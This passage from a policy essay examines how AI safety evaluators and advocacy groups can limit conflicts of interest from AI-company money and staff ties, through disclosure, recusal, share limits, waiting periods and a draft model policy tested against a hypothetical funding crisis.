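Small evaluators have the most to gain from pooled funds, where managers act as intermediaries between donors and recipients. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls these evaluators' funding "brittle and unsustainable", since many could easily come to depend on the companies whose products they assess. However, pooling makes recipients depend on the fund's managers, who in turn depend on their largest donors.

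A blind fund goes further and hides the donors' names from the recipients, so that a group cannot favour a donor it does not know about. But donors can still tell the group that they gave. In 2002 the law professors Bruce Ackerman and Ian Ayres proposed a solution for political campaigns, in which donors would give through a blind trust and could secretly take the money back within a few days. Anyone could then claim to have given, but nobody could prove it, so recipients would have little reason to believe the claim.

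From 2003, Chile let donors give to political campaigns through a confidential official channel. Donors found ways to tell the candidates anyway, and the country abolished the channel in 2016 after a series of funding scandals. AI safety is a much smaller field than Chilean politics, and an engineer who gives $2 million will probably tell someone. A blind fund could help with many medium-sized gifts but would not conceal a very large one for long. It also hides donors from the public, which conflicts with disclosure unless the fund publishes the total given by each company's employees.

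An endowment is money that a group invests and spends slowly, usually about 4% or 5% a year. It protects the group from pressure by any of its current donors. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency then worth about $665 million. The institute has since been able to campaign against AI companies without asking their staff for money.

Few groups can get an endowment large enough to live on. A group that spends $2 million a year and draws 5% of its endowment annually would need $40 million. A donor who expects transformative AI within five years will also object to locking up money that the group could spend now. The endowment's investments can also recreate the financial tie to AI companies. Epoch AI puts part of its funds into semiconductor and AI shares because it wants more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. That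 is a reasonable hedge for a group that studies trends and takes no position on policy, but an advocacy group with the same investments would lose money if its campaign to slow AI down succeeded.

### Disclosure

Disclosure works mainly by discouraging gifts that a group would be embarrassed to report, so the threshold for naming donors matters. Epoch AI lists donations of $70,000 or more, while Proof News, a nonprofit news organisation, names everyone who gives $5,000 or more in a year.

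The most informative disclosure by an evaluator comes from Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated on 3 November 2026, commits it to publishing the share of its revenue that comes from AI developers and their employees. In 2025 it received 32% from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees, 6% from those of OpenAI employees, and nothing from the companies themselves. The employees' gifts came with no restrictions on how to spend them. Readers can work out from these figures, but not from a list of donors' names, that Transluce would lose 16% of its revenue if Anthropic's staff halved their gifts.

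The figure could still understate the tie. Transluce counts someone as a developer's employee only if they worked there when they donated. An engineer who resigns in June and donates $1 million of shares in July isn't counted, although the recipient may hope for more from the same person. A better definition would include anyone who left within the past two or three years, or who still holds a large stake.

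Disclosure takes little staff time, but some donors will give less or give to other groups if they have to be named. Groups sometimes have a good reason to withhold a donor's name, since an employee who funds critics of her own company could suffer for it. In that case, the group could publish the amount and her employer without her name.

### Recusal

Recusal deals with friendships, marriages and past jobs, which a group cannot ban. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires everyone who investigates grants to list the relatives, partners, close friends, past employers, mentors and sources of income that might overlap with their work, and to update the list at least once a year. The legal team then recommends a remedy. A mild conflict might only require the investigator to tell whoever approves the grant, while a stronger one might require an independent reviewer or the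 investigator's withdrawal.

The policy has become stricter about boards. An older public summary from Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, had no section on board service. The current one generally discourages staff from joining boards, especially those of grantees, and suggests they attend as observers or send detailed feedback instead. An observer hears most of what a director hears but does not owe the organisation a duty of loyalty. If Open Philanthropy had followed this advice in 2017, Karnofsky would probably not have joined OpenAI's board.

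However, the policy covers Coefficient's staff but not its donors. It also contains no promise to publish recusals, so rejected applicants cannot find out whether anyone stepped aside.

Groups differ on how close a relationship must be to require recusal or disclosure. The Long Term Future Fund, which makes grants on risks to humanity's future, proposed in its *Request for Feedback* that a member should step aside if they were in a romantic relationship with an applicant or had been within the past year. The fund wanted few conflicts to stop a grant, and in return promised to be unusually open about them. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025) bars reporters from covering an AI company that employs their spouse. They may still cover its competitors if they disclose the marriage, although a harsh story about OpenAI could help a husband at Anthropic. Transformer does not disclose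 friendships.

Recusal is harder on a small group than a large one. If three people in a group of ten have partners or housemates at Anthropic, the group has to make decisions about the company without almost a third of its staff. One compromise is to let people with a tie give information but not decide. American heart specialists use this rule when they write treatment guidelines. According to Bak-Coleman, a panel member with ties to the maker of a drug, or of a competing drug, can join the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations. The moderators of the EA Forum (2025), the movement's main discussion site, adopted a similar rule in July 2025. When a moderator has a tie, a different moderator leads on the case, but the one with the tie can usually still comment.

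The compromise keeps the expertise, but a persuasive colleague may still influence the vote without taking part in it. Asking for written comments, which the others can check and keep, would limit this influence.

The AI safety community is so close that strict recusal could disqualify most of a group. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR would probably have to stop assessing Anthropic if it had to meet the independence rules for financial auditors. An auditor who had lived with or dated someone at the client would usually have a conflict. Gyges is right that a ban on donations does not address such ties. But if METR withdrew, Anthropic would face less scrutiny, at least until another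 evaluator had the necessary skills. METR could reduce the problem at moderate cost by moving to its own office and giving the final say on each report to someone with no friends at the company.

### Shares and jobs

A limit on shareholding is one of the easiest rules to justify, because selling shares does not make anyone worse at their job. Transformer bars its staff from owning individual shares in companies they cover, or funds that specialise in AI, but allows broad index funds. As an organisation, Transluce holds no shares in AI developers, and it bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer, directly or through a spouse or dependant, from evaluating that developer's systems. Such a rule needs a definition of "significant", and medical research has one. At the Buck Institute, a Californian centre for research on ageing, an interest in a listed company is significant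 if a person's shares and the past year's payments from the company together exceed $5,000, including those of a spouse and dependent children.

The rule is hardest on former employees who cannot yet sell their shares. Most Anthropic staff will be able to sell theirs by mid-May 2027. Until they can sell, former employees can disclose their shares and avoid work that concerns the company.

An AI company can also own part of an evaluator. Bak-Coleman cites Goodfire, a firm that studies the inner workings of AI models. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, and OpenAI announced it as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the arrangement on that ground. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but a cautious evaluator would still refuse investment from any company that competes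 with those it assesses.

Waiting periods deal with past and future jobs. AEF-1's checklist covers only whether evaluators "simultaneously" work for the company or its direct competitors, so it leaves out a job that ended last week or might begin next month. Bak-Coleman found a case of each. One member of METR's team was in talks about a job at Anthropic while METR was studying the company's research speed, and the checklist correctly recorded that nobody on the team worked there. Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures as evidence, so METR seems to have told readers more than the checklist required. Tom Cunningham moved from OpenAI to METR and then contributed to the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, but the report's checklist does not mention his earlier job.

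Conflict-of-interest rules in other fields go further back. The journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. US law bars an audit firm from auditing a listed company if one of the company's top finance executives worked on its audit for the firm within the previous year. US federal officials also may not work on a matter that affects a company they are negotiating with for a job.

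A waiting period deprives an evaluator of the knowledge it hired someone for, when that knowledge is most current. It also makes the move less attractive to the new hire. A two-year ban on judging a former employer, with permission to brief colleagues, seems a fair balance. If someone wants a job at a company, the ban on judging that company should start when the job talks do. This rule is easy to evade, because a manager can say "come and see us when the report is out" without making an offer. A group can only ask its staff to report such remarks and promise not to punish them for doing so.

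### The right to publish, outside board members and planned exits

A right to publish prevents a company or donor from suppressing a finding. Transluce refuses funding that would give a funder editorial control or forbid an area of study, and Proof News gives its donors no right to review its work. Refusing money that forbids an area of study is less common than refusing editorial control, and probably more valuable, because the history of tobacco research suggests that funders influence a field mostly by choosing which questions it studies.

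Some companies will refuse to share confidential data on these terms, so an evaluator may have to let them remove defined kinds of secrets. A company can then evade the rule by taking months to reply or by calling anything awkward a secret. A deadline prevents the delay, and publishing the number and type of removals helps limit false claims of secrecy. An evaluator may still soften its report because it hopes for access next year, which Bak-Coleman lists among the ties that AEF-1 cannot control.

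Outside board members can help when the director has the tie, since staff can hardly tell their own boss to step aside. The Hastings Center's *Conflicts of Interest Policy* (2026) requires board members to disclose a conflict before a transaction, and the minutes record it. A member must abstain from voting if they admit to a conflict or if a majority of the board finds one. The board's power to make that finding is important because the people with the strongest ties may be the least able to see them.

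An AI safety group's outside members should come from outside AI companies, safety groups and their funders. A retired judge or the former head of a patients' charity would qualify. Such people need time to learn the subject, and they rely on the director for most of their information. A director can also defeat the purpose by choosing an agreeable friend from another profession. Fixed terms make this harder, as does letting the outside members choose their own successors.

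Planning an exit in advance protects a group from staying in a partnership that no longer does any good. EDF had the right to leave its project with McDonald's, but it is easy to leave such a right unused. A group should write down beforehand what would make it leave, for instance if the company blocks a publication or drops the promise at the center of the partnership. The agreement can also end automatically after a year unless the board renews it. Staff who want to continue then have to argue for it, and the group can leave without accusing a friendly company of bad faith.

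When METR advised Anthropic on its first responsible scaling policy, it could have required the company to stop citing METR's help once the company dropped its promise to pause. A company may dislike such terms and pick a less demanding partner. The group also has to announce its exit, or outsiders will assume the partnership ended on good terms.

### What older campaigning groups do

Environmental and human rights groups have lived with this problem for half a century, and they have settled on different rules.

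| Organisation | Main rule | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Greenpeace | Takes no money from companies, governments or political parties, and screens large private gifts | Wealthy individuals and foundations |
| Amnesty International | Takes no government money for research or campaigning, and takes company money only after vetting | Government grants for human rights education |
| Environmental Defense Fund | Takes no payment from the companies it advises in partnerships | Foundations that those companies' owners control |

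Greenpeace can follow the strictest rule because it has millions of small donors. AI safety groups would find that rule very hard to copy in full, since hardly any of them have a mass membership. Amnesty once combined its funding rules with a kind of recusal. For decades, its members generally did not work on cases in their own countries, partly for their own safety and partly to avoid accusations of taking sides at home. Amnesty later relaxed this rule because local members often knew the most and wanted to act on what they knew.

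EDF's experience most resembles the problem of donations from Anthropic's founders. EDF has worked with Walmart since the mid-2000s without taking the company's money. But the Walton Family Foundation, which the heirs of Walmart's founder control, has been one of EDF's large donors, and a member of the family has sat on its board. These ties may not have changed EDF's advice to Walmart, but a ban on company money still seems inadequate when the company's largest shareholders can give instead.

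### Whether rules protect judgement and trust

The best evidence that rules can protect judgement comes from hospitals. In a 2017 paper, Ian Larkin and colleagues studied 19 American teaching hospitals that had restricted gifts and visits from drug companies' sales staff. They compared about 2,100 doctors there with more than 24,000 similar doctors elsewhere. After the restrictions, the promoted drugs' share of prescriptions fell by 1.67 percentage points from an average of 19.3%, a relative drop of about 9%. Prescribing changed clearly at eight of the 11 hospitals that limited both gifts and visits and had a way to enforce the limits, but at only one of the other eight.

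The hospitals chose their own rules, so the stricter ones may have differed in other ways. Still, the pattern suggests that a group gains little from a single unenforced rule. The effect was also modest, as we would expect if much of drug companies' influence comes from something other than lunches and visits.

Rules about funding can also affect trust. In an experiment published in 2012, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues gave 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials. When the summary named a drug company as the funder, the odds that a doctor was willing to prescribe the drug were about half what they were when it named the government's National Institutes of Health. The doctors discounted even rigorous trials if a company had funded them. A group that refuses company money may therefore persuade readers who would otherwise have doubted a sound report.

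Rules do much less to persuade opponents. METR and the Tarbell Center both refuse company money, and Tarbell also keeps what its director, Cillian Crosson, calls "a strict firewall" between its funding and the journalists it supports. According to Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, Crosson still had to defend the centre against attempts, which he blamed on OpenAI, to discredit its journalists' work. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some outside evaluators over their close ties to effective altruism. That complaint is about the evaluators' friends and donors, so a ban on company money does not answer it. Board members and donors from outside the movement would do more to answer it.

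### A model policy for an advocacy group of ten

The draft below is for a group that spends $2 million a year campaigning for AI safety laws. A "linked donor" is anyone who works for a frontier AI company, left one within the past two years, or holds more than $1 million of shares in one, as well as anyone in that person's household. The group asks everyone who gives $5,000 or more whether this applies to them. Three of the five board members are outsiders, and they choose one of themselves as conflicts officer.

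| Subject | Rule | Who decides | What the group publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company money | None from frontier AI companies or funds they control | Nobody can waive this | The value of any free model access |
| Linked donors | At most 5% of the year's income from all linked donors at one company, including gifts through advisers and pooled funds; nothing from executives | Director, with a yearly check by the conflicts officer | The total for each company |
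| Other large donors | A written plan to find more donors if one source exceeds 30% of income | Board | Every donor of $5,000 or more a year |
| Shares | Staff, board members and their households hold no more than $5,000 in any frontier AI company; the group sells donated shares within five working days | Conflicts officer | Any extra time given to sell |
| Relationships | People with a partner, close relative or housemate at a company take no part in decisions about it; close friends of its staff may comment in writing | Conflicts officer | The number of recusals, without names |
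| Jobs | No decisions about a former employer for two years, or about a company from the start of job talks | Conflicts officer | Staff members' employers over the past four years |
| Board | Outsiders have had no job, funding, shares or family in AI companies or AI safety groups for four years | Outside members | Every member's interests |
| Publications | Companies get ten working days to point out errors and secrets, but have no veto | Director | The kinds of material removed |
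| Partnerships | Each ends after a year unless renewed, and has written conditions for leaving earlier | Outside members | The terms, and the reason for any early exit |
| Emergencies | Once in five years, the limit on linked donors can rise from 5% to 25% | Outside members, unanimously | The decision and reasons within 14 days |

The $5,000 thresholds follow Proof News and the Buck Institute. The 5% limit is low enough that if every linked donor at one company stopped giving, the group would lose only $100,000, or half of one job if each job costs $200,000. A higher limit would bring in more money but give the director more reason to worry about those donors' opinions. An evaluator should set the limit at zero, as METR does, because outsiders can check less of its work. A research institute that publishes all its methods could safely set a higher limit.

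The policy creates a lot of work for the conflicts officer, who might spend a day or two a month on it. The group should pay for that time, since an unpaid volunteer is likely to approve things without checking them carefully. The policy also relies on people to report their own ties. A small group has no means of investigating its staff's friendships, and trying to would probably do more harm than the friendships do.

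### The policy in a bad year

In late 2027 the group's largest donor withdraws. The group expects $600,000 from its other donors next year and has $200,000 in reserve, which leaves it $1.2 million short of its usual budget. An engineer at Anthropic, who has no management role and has never met the director, then offers the group $1.2 million in a single unrestricted cash payment. The situation is realistic. Pollard describes nonprofits already preparing for money from Anthropic's listing, and other donors may leave the field if they expect Anthropic's staff to fund it.

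Existing policies differ on how much the director could accept. Transluce's policy would let her accept the whole offer and disclose it. METR's early rule would have let her accept just under $600,000, while its current rule would require her to refuse all of it. The table shows how the model policy would apply.

| | Whole gift | Emergency limit (25%) | Ordinary limit (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift accepted | $1.2 million | $200,000 | About $32,000 |
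| Money for the year, with reserves | $2 million | $1 million | About $832,000 |
| Jobs it pays for | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Gift as a share of the year's income | 67% | 25% | 5% |

The director has a strong argument for taking the whole gift. The group can't criticise anyone if it closes, and the engineer attached no conditions and can't take the money back. But two thirds of the group's income would come from one person at one company. A year later it would face the same gap, and everyone on the staff would know that she was the person most likely to fill it. If Anthropic backed a weak bill that spring, the group would have to decide how loudly to oppose it while hoping for a second gift.

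The test also reveals a fault in the draft's emergency clause. It pays for only one more job than the ordinary limit, and to use the clause the group has to announce that it relaxed its rules for an Anthropic employee. The group will also be most tempted to use it when it is most dependent. The group would do better to delete the clause and require a reserve of six months' spending, or $1 million. With that reserve and the ordinary limit, it could have kept eight people for the year while it looked for other donors. To save that much, it would have had to employ one fewer person for five years.

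That advice comes too late for a group that is already in trouble. It should accept the $32,000, cut its staff to four and look for a partner to merge with. A larger group with $6 million of its own income could take in the remaining staff and accept about $350,000 from the engineer without exceeding the 5% limit. She could give the rest to safety groups that never have to judge her employer.

If four people cannot do useful work and no other group wants to merge with it, the group should probably close. It is valuable mainly because legislators can believe it when it criticises an AI company or chooses not to, and they would have good reason to stop believing it if an Anthropic employee paid for most of its work. A group that campaigned only for, say, a law requiring DNA orders to be screened to stop biological attacks could take the whole gift, disclose it publicly and spend the year finding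 other donors, because Anthropic has little reason to oppose such a law.
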